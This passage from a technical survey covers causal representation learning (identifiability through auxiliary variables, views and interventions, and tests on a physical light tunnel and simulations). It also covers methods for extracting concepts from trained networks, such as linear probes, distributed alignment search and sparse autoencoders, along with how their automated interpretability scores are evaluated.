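where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. The correlation between size and height is then −0.71, so a method that looks for independent coordinates can't return both. It could return size and the sum $z_1 + z_2$, which equals $u_2$ and is independent of size. That pair describes every picture completely, but its second coordinate measures how high a shape sits for its size. If someone enlarges a shape and holds it in place, the coordinate changes although the height doesn't.

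*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) replaces statistical independence with causal autonomy, meaning that someone could intervene on each variable separately. For example, a sink and a mirror tend to appear in the same photographs, but someone could take down the mirror and leave the sink.

The two equations for the sinking shapes are a small structural causal model. In such a model, the noise terms are usually independent, and the arrows from causes to effects never form a loop. An intervention on one variable replaces that variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. A soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes, for instance by making large shapes sink half as far. A perfect intervention removes the dependence but lets the variable stay random, and a do-intervention sets the variable to a fixed value.

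### Auxiliary variables and second views

We can't identify the true factors from unlabelled observations of an unchanging source, as we saw with the rotation argument, but we can if the source changes in a known way. Suppose that position $z_1$ and size $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians on Monday, and that the variance of position rises to 4 on Tuesday. The coordinates rotated by 45 degrees have a covariance of $\tfrac12(\operatorname{Var} z_1 - \operatorname{Var} z_2)$, which is 0 on Monday but 1.5 on Tuesday, so only the original axes are independent on both days.

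The day is an auxiliary variable, meaning something observed alongside each image that affects how the factors are distributed. The identifiable VAE (iVAE), published by Khemakhem and colleagues in 2020, is a variational autoencoder that uses such a variable. It can recover the factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each, if the auxiliary variable takes enough sufficiently different values and the factors come from a suitable family of distributions. However, Squires and colleagues note that the factors must also be independent once the auxiliary variable is known. The sinking shapes don't meet that condition, because size still affects height on any given day.

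A second view of the same situation can help even when factors cause one another. Suppose a camera records an object's size, height and colour, while a scale's reading depends only on its size. Size is then the only factor that both recordings share. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a method of this kind, published by Dingling Yao and colleagues in 2024. The method trains an encoder for each view and looks for what the views have in common. The factors can have almost any smooth distribution, but each view must be injective (no two settings may give the same recording).

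The method identifies the shared block of factors, up to an invertible transformation. If two cameras share size and height, the block contains only those two factors, but its coordinates may mix them. Separating them requires another view that shares only one of them.

Brehmer and colleagues also showed in 2022 how to learn a causal graph from pairs of views taken before and after an intervention. Squires and colleagues consider unpaired data more realistic in biology. Sequencing a cell destroys it, so nobody can sequence the same cell both before and after changing one of its genes.

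### Interventions and time

When observations don't come in pairs, one can compare whole collections of them. Each collection comes from a different environment, in which someone has intervened on one latent variable, while the mixing function stays the same. In their 2023 paper on contrastive causal representation learning, Buchholz and colleagues assume that the latent variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise, but allow the mixing to be non-linear. Their method learns by contrasting observations from different environments, and is meant to recover both the variables and the graph if there is an intervention on each variable.

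In a time series, the previous step can serve as the auxiliary variable. If causes take time to act, the factors in one video frame depend on the previous frame but not directly on each other, so they are independent given that frame. CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022) uses this structure together with a record of which factor someone intervened on at each step. It assumes that the causal rules stay the same over time, that each step depends directly only on the one before it, and that no effect is instantaneous. It allows a factor to occupy several coordinates, which suits quantities such as angles.

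### Tasks that depend on few factors

In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) use labels for many tasks instead of interventions. They assume that each task depends on only a few factors, and that different tasks depend on different ones. For example, one task might require only size and another only height. A predictor for either task then needs one coordinate if the representation separates size from height, but two if it mixes them.

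In this model, the label for a task depends on $W f(x)$, where $f(x)$ contains the true factors and $W$ has non-zero columns only for the factors that the task uses. If the learned representation is $L f(x)$ for some invertible matrix $L$, the weights $W L^{-1}$ give the same predictions. $W L^{-1}$ has as many non-zero columns as $W$ if $L$ only reorders and rescales the factors, but usually has more if $L$ mixes them.

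Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a representation must be disentangled if it fits every task perfectly and no predictor uses more coordinates than the true one. The factors may cause one another, and the map from images to factors doesn't need to be invertible. However, the theorem requires a large amount of supervision. It assumes infinitely many tasks, and tasks that use the same factors must combine them with a broad range of weights rather than a few fixed ones.

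The same argument applies to whether separate factors help with later tasks. Lachapelle and colleagues show that an ordinary linear predictor fitted by maximum likelihood makes identical predictions from separate factors and from an invertible linear mixture of them. This is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' tests with logistic regression, in which separate factors gave no reliable benefit. When the predictor was penalised for using many inputs, separate factors gave better predictions in a simulation where only 5% of them mattered and there were very few training examples. The advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew.

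Researchers also apply sparsity to the mechanisms that connect factors. If each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or actions, coordinates that mix factors will generally have more dependencies.

### How an intervention exposes a hidden variable

Squires and colleagues work out the fully linear case. Their proof is constructive, and two variables are enough to show how it works.

Scale each noise term to have variance 1 and solve the equations for the noise. This gives $\varepsilon = Bz$, where row $i$ of $B$ has non-zero entries only for variable $i$ and its direct causes. For the sinking shapes,

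$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

because the noise behind size is $z_1$ and the noise behind height is $z_1 + z_2$. The noise terms are uncorrelated, so the inverse of the covariance matrix of $z$ is $B^\top B$.

The learner sees $x = Gz$ rather than $z$. The matrix $G$ is unknown but loses no information, so some matrix $H$ reverses it, with $z = Hx$. The inverse covariance matrix of the observations, which the learner can estimate, is therefore

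$$\Theta = H^\top B^\top B H = \sum_i v_i v_i^\top, \qquad v_i = H^\top b_i,$$

where $b_i$ is row $i$ of $B$ written as a column. (If there are more observed than latent variables, the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse, and a pseudoinverse takes its place.) Each term in the sum is a matrix of rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

An intervention on variable $i$ changes only that variable's equation, so it changes only row $i$ of $B$. All the other terms cancel when we compare the two environments:

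$$\Theta' - \Theta = v_i' v_i'^\top - v_i v_i^\top.$$

A difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two. If the variable has no causes, row $i$ has a single non-zero entry both before and after the intervention. Both $v_i$ and $v_i'$ are then multiples of row $i$ of $H$, so the difference has rank one. If the variable does have causes, the rank is two, provided the intervention does more than rescale the row. Squires and colleagues therefore have to exclude soft interventions that change only the amount of noise, because these would just rescale the row.

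To put numbers on this, suppose that the learner observes $x_1 = z_1 + 2z_2$ and $x_2 = z_1 + 3z_2$. Then size is $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and height is $x_2 - x_1$, but the learner doesn't know that. There are three environments. In the first, nobody intervenes. In the second, someone halves the standard deviation of size. In the third, someone cuts the link from size to height and leaves the variance of height's noise at 1. The inverse covariance matrices are

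$$\Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & -8 \\ -8 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Theta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 40 & -26 \\ -26 & 17 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Theta_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -7 \\ -7 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting the first matrix from each of the other two gives

$$\Theta_1 - \Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 27 & -18 \\ -18 & 12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta_2 - \Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

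Both rows of $\Theta_1 - \Theta_0$ are multiples of (3, −2), so it has rank one. The learner can conclude that the second environment changed a variable with no causes, and that this variable is proportional to $3x_1 - 2x_2$, which is size. The matrix $\Theta_2 - \Theta_0$ has determinant −1 and therefore rank two, so the variable changed in the third environment has a cause. That cause must be size, because there are only two variables.

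The learner finds height using the third environment, where the two variables are independent. $\Theta_2$ must therefore be the sum of a rank-one matrix for size, built from (3, −2), and a rank-one matrix for height. Subtracting $c^2$ times the matrix for size leaves a determinant of $1 - c^2$, so the remaining matrix has rank one only if $c^2 = 1$. Its rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so height is $x_2 - x_1$, up to sign and scale. The same subtraction from $\Theta_0$ leaves a matrix whose rows are multiples of (2, −1), which is the sum of (3, −2) and (−1, 1). So normally the noise behind height equals size plus height. Rearranging this gives the original equation $z_2 = -z_1 + u_2$, so the learner has recovered the arrow and its strength.

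With more variables, the learner begins with the rank-one differences and removes the directions they reveal from all the others. If a difference then has only one dimension left, it belongs to a variable whose causes have all been found. Leaving each known direction out of the removal in turn shows which ones are needed to reduce the difference to one dimension. Repeating this process orders the variables so that each comes after its direct and indirect causes. Soft interventions are enough to recover this order, but Squires and colleagues' method needs perfect interventions to recover the variables themselves and to distinguish direct causes from indirect ones.

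In the worst case, one missing intervention makes the answer ambiguous. Without the third environment, two independent variables, $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$, fit all the data. The second is size plus height, which an independence-seeking method might have returned, and only an intervention on height shows that it is wrong. Squires and colleagues prove in general that $d$ latent variables need $d$ interventions in the worst case, besides data without interventions. For variables that researchers can measure directly, the number is $d - 1$.

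### Lung cancer cells

Squires and colleagues tried the method on 90,000 lung cancer cells carrying different mutations of the gene KRAS. They treated each of 83 mutations as an intervention on one hidden variable and used the activity of 83 genes as the observations. Several mutations at two positions in the KRAS protein, G12 and G13, acted on hidden variables that affected many others. This is encouraging because mutations at those positions are known to drive cancer. Squires and colleagues also estimated the hidden variables for 589 lung cancer patients and found that five were associated with survival at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1.

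Squires and colleagues call these results exploratory. Caution makes sense because nobody knows the true hidden variables in these cells, and a mutation may well alter more than one of them. The dataset is also small for the method, with about 1,100 cells per mutation on average. Their simulation based on parameters estimated from the cell data used sample sizes from 1 million to 100 million, even with only ten mutations.

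### The light tunnel

Gamella and colleagues used a light tunnel to check whether methods can recover the known factors of a real system. The tunnel is a long chamber with a lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, light sensors, and a camera behind the filters. A computer controls the five factors: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The observations are the camera images and sensor readings.

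The optics are simple. The colours in the image depend almost linearly on the three lights, except where the camera is overexposed. The filters dim the light according to the squared cosine of the difference between their angles, and reflections from their frames reveal each angle separately. Different inputs therefore give different images. A small network trained with the correct answers for 5,000 images predicted the inputs on new ones with an $R^2$ of 0.976. ($R^2$ is the share of a factor's variation that the predictor explains.)

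The team tested Buchholz and colleagues' contrastive method, Yao and colleagues' multiview method, and CITRIS, each from a different family. They chose the inputs to satisfy each method's assumptions about causes and interventions, so that only the step from inputs to observations was outside their control. They repeated each test on simulated data, using a neural network they had trained to produce noise-free images from the same five inputs.

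| | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: MCC (higher is better) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive method: errors in the graph (lower is better) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average $R^2$ for the right factor (higher is better) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: largest $R^2$ for a wrong factor (lower is better) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method received 10,000 images without interventions and, for each input, 10,000 images with an intervention on that input. It recovered the factors fairly well on simulated images. On real ones its MCC fell to 0.285, lower than the 0.45 that five independent factors would score if mixed in equal proportions. Five training runs with different random starts gave very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues tried 54 combinations of other settings, but none helped much.

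They attribute the failure to noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors of their own, and the filters change how much both matter. The method has to detect interventions in the learned coordinates, and they suggest it lacks the statistical power to do so when the observations are noisy. That is plausible, but the two sets of images also differ because the simulator smooths away fine detail in the reflections from the filter frames, and those reflections carry information about the individual angles.

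For the multiview method, Gamella and colleagues paired the camera images with three other views. One combined the lamp's electric current with readings from the first two light sensors, which depend only on the three colours. The other two were direct measurements of the filter angles. The method recovered the colours from the first pairing, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. This was surprising because different colours can produce similar readings in that view, which violates the method's injectivity condition.

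It failed on the angles, even though the conditions did hold there and the second view was almost a copy of the true angles. The encoders for the angle sensors learned their part correctly, but the image encoder didn't pick up the angles. The same image encoder reached an $R^2$ of 0.993 when trained with the correct angles, so the images do contain that information. Gamella and colleagues guess that colours are easier because images already come in red, green and blue channels, but they stress that they formed this explanation after seeing the results.

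CITRIS did badly on both kinds of data, although it was trained for 80,000 steps with a record of every intervention. Gamella and colleagues suspect that one of its interacting parts fails and worsens the others, but they could not find out which. They also left out the original work's procedure for choosing the best model, because it uses the true factors, which would not normally be available. They saw no sign in the scores during training that this had led them to a worse model.

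The multiview method and CITRIS did about as badly on simulated data as on real data, so real optics can't be the main problem for them. Their guarantees concern the best possible solution given unlimited data. Training may not find that solution, and 60,000 or 80,000 observations may be too few. The team had checked its code by reproducing earlier synthetic experiments and had consulted the developers of two of the methods, but it could not rule out that a different network architecture would have worked.

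Gamella and colleagues state two limits on what the tunnel can test. They programmed the causal relations among the inputs, so the experiment can't show whether real causal relations have the form that the methods assume. And a method that succeeds in the tunnel may still fail elsewhere, so failures are much more informative than successes. Even the failures are limited evidence, because they tested only three methods, chosen partly because code was available, and other methods in the same families might do better.

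### Are the scores misleading?

The usual scores become harder to interpret when factors cause one another. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and cites the light-tunnel study for it. If size largely determines height, a coordinate that contains only size will still have a high $R^2$ for height.

MCC has a similar weakness. Suppose the learned coordinates are $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$, and both factors have the same variance. The MCC is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the mixture is the same. It reaches exactly 1 only if the factors are perfectly correlated, so Yao and colleagues overstate the effect when they claim that a mixture of this kind scores exactly 1.

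Yao and colleagues propose a score called T-MEX. For each coordinate and each factor, a statistical test checks whether the two are still related once all the other factors are known. T-MEX counts how often the test result differs from what the method's theory predicts, so a lower score is better. In a simulation, a well-trained coordinate meant to contain one factor had an $R^2$ of 0.998 for that factor, but also 0.75 and 0.80 for two factors it should have left out. Its T-MEX was only 0.12. When they deliberately mixed the other two factors into the coordinate, the $R^2$ for the intended factor was still 0.94, but T-MEX rose to 2. Unlike $R^2$, T-MEX also tracked the error in a causal estimate that used the coordinate.

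The T-MEX score was also applied to videos of ants from an experiment on how exposure to a pathogen affects grooming. Among the models that recognised grooming with an accuracy above 80%, out of 2,400 trained, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates of the effect than those with a T-MEX of 1. The test needs true values of the relevant variables for some of the data, so it can't replace labels.

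This criticism explains little of the methods' poor results in the light tunnel. Correlated factors can inflate a representation's scores, but the multiview method's scores for the angles were too low. Correlation also can't explain why CITRIS scored highly for the wrong factors, because Gamella and colleagues computed those scores on data in which they had set the inputs independently.

Yao and colleagues also point out that rescaling the factors can cause problems. Suppose a learned coordinate equals the cube of an object's size. It contains all the information about size, so one can use it to correct for size when studying something else. But one can't use it to calculate how far an object sinks for each unit of size without knowing how the coordinate relates to size.

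### Tests in more realistic simulations

Two papers use the light tunnel for other problems. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts a sensor reading from known lamp settings, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) examines whether predictors still work when conditions change. The second paper includes predictions from images, but neither paper tests whether a method can recover the factors without labels for them.

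To test factor recovery, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built *CausalVerse*, a large set of realistic simulated images and videos, including physical experiments, robots and traffic. They first tested methods without making the data fit the methods' assumptions. On three image scenes, a network trained with the correct answers averaged an MCC of 0.99, while the four other methods averaged between 0.26 and 0.58. Five methods for time series, including iVAE, scored between 0.17 and 0.25 on two video scenes.

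Three of the four image methods still had an average $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.97. They kept most of the information about the factors but did not separate it into one coordinate per factor. Two of them were designed to identify only blocks of factors, so a low MCC does not mean they failed at what they were designed to do. The method with the highest MCC requires at least $2n + 1$ environments for $n$ changing factors, and the original data contained only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a scene with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved. In a separate test, wrong environment labels hurt its performance more than too little variation did.

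A similar gap appears in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), which also uses CausalVerse because true factors are hard to label in real data. In two of its tests, a contrastive training objective reached an $R^2$ of 0.92 and 0.94, but an MCC of only 0.36 and 0.62.

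## How are concepts extracted from a network that is already trained?

If people can label inputs with a concept, the simplest way to find it in a trained network is to look for a direction in the activations that predicts the labels. When they have no labels, or don't know which concepts to look for, they can split the activations into recurring parts and then work out what each part responds to.

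### Starting from a known concept

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one layer of a network. For a yes-or-no concept it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept applies. Training sets $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples and leaves the network itself unchanged. To look for size in a network that names the white shapes, for instance, one would label some images as large or small, record their activations and fit the probe. If it works on new images, the layer contains information about size, and $w$ is a direction along which one can read it.

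A network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. Size may affect the activations simply because bigger shapes cover more pixels, without changing which shape the network predicts.

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. To test whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, for example, researchers fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of striped images from those of random images, and take the direction $v$ perpendicular to the boundary. Then they measure how quickly the network's zebra score $s$ rises as the activation $h$ moves along $v$, which is $\nabla s(h) \cdot v$, and count the share of zebra images for which this is positive. A high share suggests that the zebra score depends on something like stripes, but the direction may also reflect whatever else the striped images had in common,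 such as grass in the background.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests a more detailed hypothesis, that the network carries out a particular simple algorithm. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. They take the part of the source run's activation that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables and copy it into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would if that variable took its value from the source.

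Their example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). One might guess that $h_1$ stores the first input. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's first input with the source's gives (1, 1), so the output should become "true". But copying $h_1$ across gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false".

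The guess fails because the neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, copy the first coordinate and undo the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true". In a real network nobody knows the right rotation $R$, so DAS learns it by gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment that trains the network. The activation after a swap is

$$h' = R^\top\big(M R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - M)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big),$$

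where $M$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues reached 100% with DAS on two tasks. In the first, a small network judged whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. DAS found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed in a single word, and DAS found a subspace for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that this subspace split into separate representations of the two words. Despite the perfect score, the network had stored the words rather than the relation between them.

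DAS originally required a manual search for the right size of each subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made the size learnable and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this family of methods "what-then-where" because researchers first hypothesize a concept and then look for its location in the network. These methods therefore can't find a concept that nobody has thought of.

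### Splitting activations without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then repeats this among the directions perpendicular to those already found. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent directions instead. Non-negative factorisation approximates a table of activations, with one row per input, as a product of two tables without negative entries, $H \approx UV$. The parts can then add up but never cancel, which often makes them easier to interpret, but the method requires activations that are not negative.

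PCA and ICA return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few if the network uses superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features as directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

If only one of the three features is on at a time, each equally often and at strength 1, the activations vary equally in every direction. PCA therefore can't distinguish one axis from another by variance, and any two axes it returns can match at most one of the features.

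A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have as many atoms as its designer likes. Its encoder computes the code $f$, and its decoder computes the rebuilt activation $\hat h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(E h + b), \qquad \hat h = D f + a.$$

$E$ has one row per atom, $D$ is the dictionary, and $a$ and $b$ are constant vectors. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so an atom is either off or on with some positive strength. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises the average of

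$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|,$$

where $d_i$ is atom $i$. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second, an L1 penalty, charges for every active atom. Multiplying by the atom's length closes a loophole: otherwise training could halve $f_i$ and double $d_i$, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, closed it by fixing every atom's length at 1. They also used the transposed dictionary as the encoder, $E = D^\top$, so each atom has the same direction for detecting a feature and for rebuilding it.

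The L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths of the atoms that remain active. If a single atom of length 1 should be active at strength $s$, the loss $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$, so the reconstructed activation is too short. Top-K SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest values of the code, set the others to zero and train on reconstruction error alone, as *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes for a model of brain recordings. The designer can therefore choose the number of active atoms directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ to reach it.

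A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but predicts the output of a block of the network from the block's input:

$$m(h) \approx D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(E h + b) + a,$$

where $m$ is the block's computation. An SAE atom describes something present at one point in the network. A transcoder atom links a pattern in the block's input to a change in its output, so a set of them can stand in for a step of the computation.

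### The limits of a one-step encoder

Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder may return the wrong code. Take the three directions at 120 degrees as the atoms, and the transposed dictionary with ReLU and no constants as the encoder. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, then

$$D^\top d_1 = (1,\,-0.5,\,-0.5) \;\longrightarrow\; (1,\,0,\,0),$$

which is exactly right. If the first two are both on at strength 1, the activation is $d_1 + d_2 = (0.5,\,0.87)$, and

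$$D^\top (d_1 + d_2) = (0.5,\,0.5,\,-1) \;\longrightarrow\; (0.5,\,0.5,\,0).$$

The encoder picks the right atoms, but the decoder rebuilds a vector half as long as the original because $d_1$ and $d_2$ point partly in opposite directions. Each atom therefore lowers the other's reading by 0.5. A Top-K rule would not help, since it would select the same two atoms at the same strengths.

Other weights would not solve the problem. Let $w$ and $b$ be the encoder's weights and constant for the first atom. The output should be 1 for $d_1$, $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$, which requires $w \cdot d_2 = 0$ and $w \cdot d_3 = 0$. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, so $w = 0$ and the encoder would give the same output for every input, including those in which the first feature is off.

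A method that takes several steps can find the right code. It encodes whatever the last reconstruction left out, adds the result to the code and applies ReLU again:

$$f \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f + D^\top(h - Df)\big).$$

Starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0), this gives (0.75, 0.75, 0), then (0.875, 0.875, 0), and converges to (1, 1, 0). SAEs use only one step because it takes little compute, which matters when there are millions of atoms and a new activation for every token. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the atoms overlap much less than in this example, but many more of them are active at once.

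Training also has to find the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. An average of 20 features were on at a time, and the SAEs had the right number of atoms and of active atoms. When all the features were equally common, a Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three newer variants recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits active atoms across a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input, found 3 of the 3,200 features.

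When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the Top-K SAE recovered 43% and the other variants 7–9%. They found almost only the most frequent features. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier successes on artificial data typically involved only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas this test had 32 times as many. The artificial features turned on independently of one another, unlike real ones, so the results don't translate directly into a recovery rate for language models. But they show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its atoms are wrong.

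### Describing the atoms

A trained SAE provides a numbered list of unnamed atoms. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons from examples of text that activated them, and other researchers adapted the procedure to SAEs. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran the network over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each atom was active. For each atom, they gave a second language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and had it write a short description of what the passages had in common. They estimated the cost at $200 per million atoms.

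Descriptions based only on the passages that activate an atom most strongly tend to be precise, but often don't fit its weaker activations. If the passages come evenly from all levels of activation, the description can become too vague to be useful.

To score a description, researchers test whether a language model can use it to predict the atom's behaviour on other passages.

| Score | What the scoring model does with the description |
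|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's strength on every token; the score is the correlation with the real values |
| Detection | Judges whether anything in a passage activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones that activate the feature |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage's words with and without the description, which should help more on activating passages |
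| Embedding | Converts description and passage to vectors and checks how similar they are |
| Intervention | Reads text that the network wrote while someone altered the feature, and estimates how well the description fits |

Only intervention scoring tests what a feature does to the network's output. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the network produce words about reputation. However, they could not find a simple pattern in the text that activated the feature, and its detection score was only 0.6.

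A poor score may result from a bad description rather than a bad feature, so *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested features without descriptions. People or language models were shown five passages, four of which activated the same feature, and asked to pick out the one that didn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 features from a small language model, people succeeded 65% of the time overall and 78% when the activations were strongest. The scores of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 correlated with theirs at about 0.85. The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so we don't know how well other people would do.

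### Results on language models

Cunningham and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. In the early layers, SAE features had much higher simulation scores than single neurons, random directions, principal components or independent components. But by layer 4 independent components scored about as well, and in the last layer SAE features scored barely higher than the alternatives.

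Even where SAEs did best on average, the quality of individual descriptions varied widely. Among the first five features in the dictionary for layer 1, the description "the number '5'", with some activity on names and nouns, scored 0.57. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no prediction.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the network's predictions. They used sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. The network has to supply the recipient's name. They ran the network on a version with a different recipient and copied feature values from that run into the run on the original sentence, one feature at a time. They needed to copy fewer SAE features than principal components to bring the network's predictions equally close to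 those for the other name. In another experiment, removing a feature for apostrophes mainly made the network less likely to predict the "s" that often follows one.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. Many of the features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. They also asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text that activated a feature matched the feature's description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. They chose the first four features they examined this way, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, because these were easy to describe, so the ratings are weak evidence about the other features. When they fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude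 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 2% of the atoms in the smallest dictionary and 65% of those in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million working atoms rather than 34 million. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception and power-seeking, but warned against concluding much from their existence, because a model can represent the concept of lying even if it doesn't lie.

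Newer studies have mostly extended this approach or made it cheaper. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) described and scored 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B for about $50, including $45 for scoring. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free-form descriptions with a structured language, which made them shorter and more consistent without making them less accurate. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used AI agents to propose competing descriptions and test them on specially written prompts. On Gemma 2 models, this produced better descriptions than writing them in a single attempt.

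Some researchers use SAE features to study text rather than the network. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites 2025 work by Movva and colleagues, in which a feature for mentions of food safety problems predicted lower restaurant ratings. Unlike people trying to understand the network, researchers studying text don't need to know whether the network learned a feature in training or merely passed on a pattern in its input.

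### High scores from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) with random weights. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In some versions they kept the original embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and in others they randomised those too. They also tested the models as they were before training.

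As a control, they fed the trained models a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time. They described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, in which such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

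Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure may come from the input. Suppose the activations entering a layer are already sums of a few atoms, $h = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies them by random weights $W$ produces

$$Wh = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse code with a different dictionary. A random network can therefore keep different words apart, and an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "the". Such a feature is very easy to describe. In experiments with artificial data, random networks with non-linear steps even seemed to make their input sparser, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

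Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature's activity was concentrated on one token or spread over many, and here the trained and random models differed. In trained models the activity became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, while in random models the features generally stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

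*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a follow-up on Pythia-1B that uses detection instead of fuzzing. The trained model's features scored only slightly higher on detection than the random model's. They did much better on most tests that use labelled concepts, although the random model's features scored higher on one. The benchmark was designed to compare SAEs on the same network, so these comparisons between different networks are hard to interpret.

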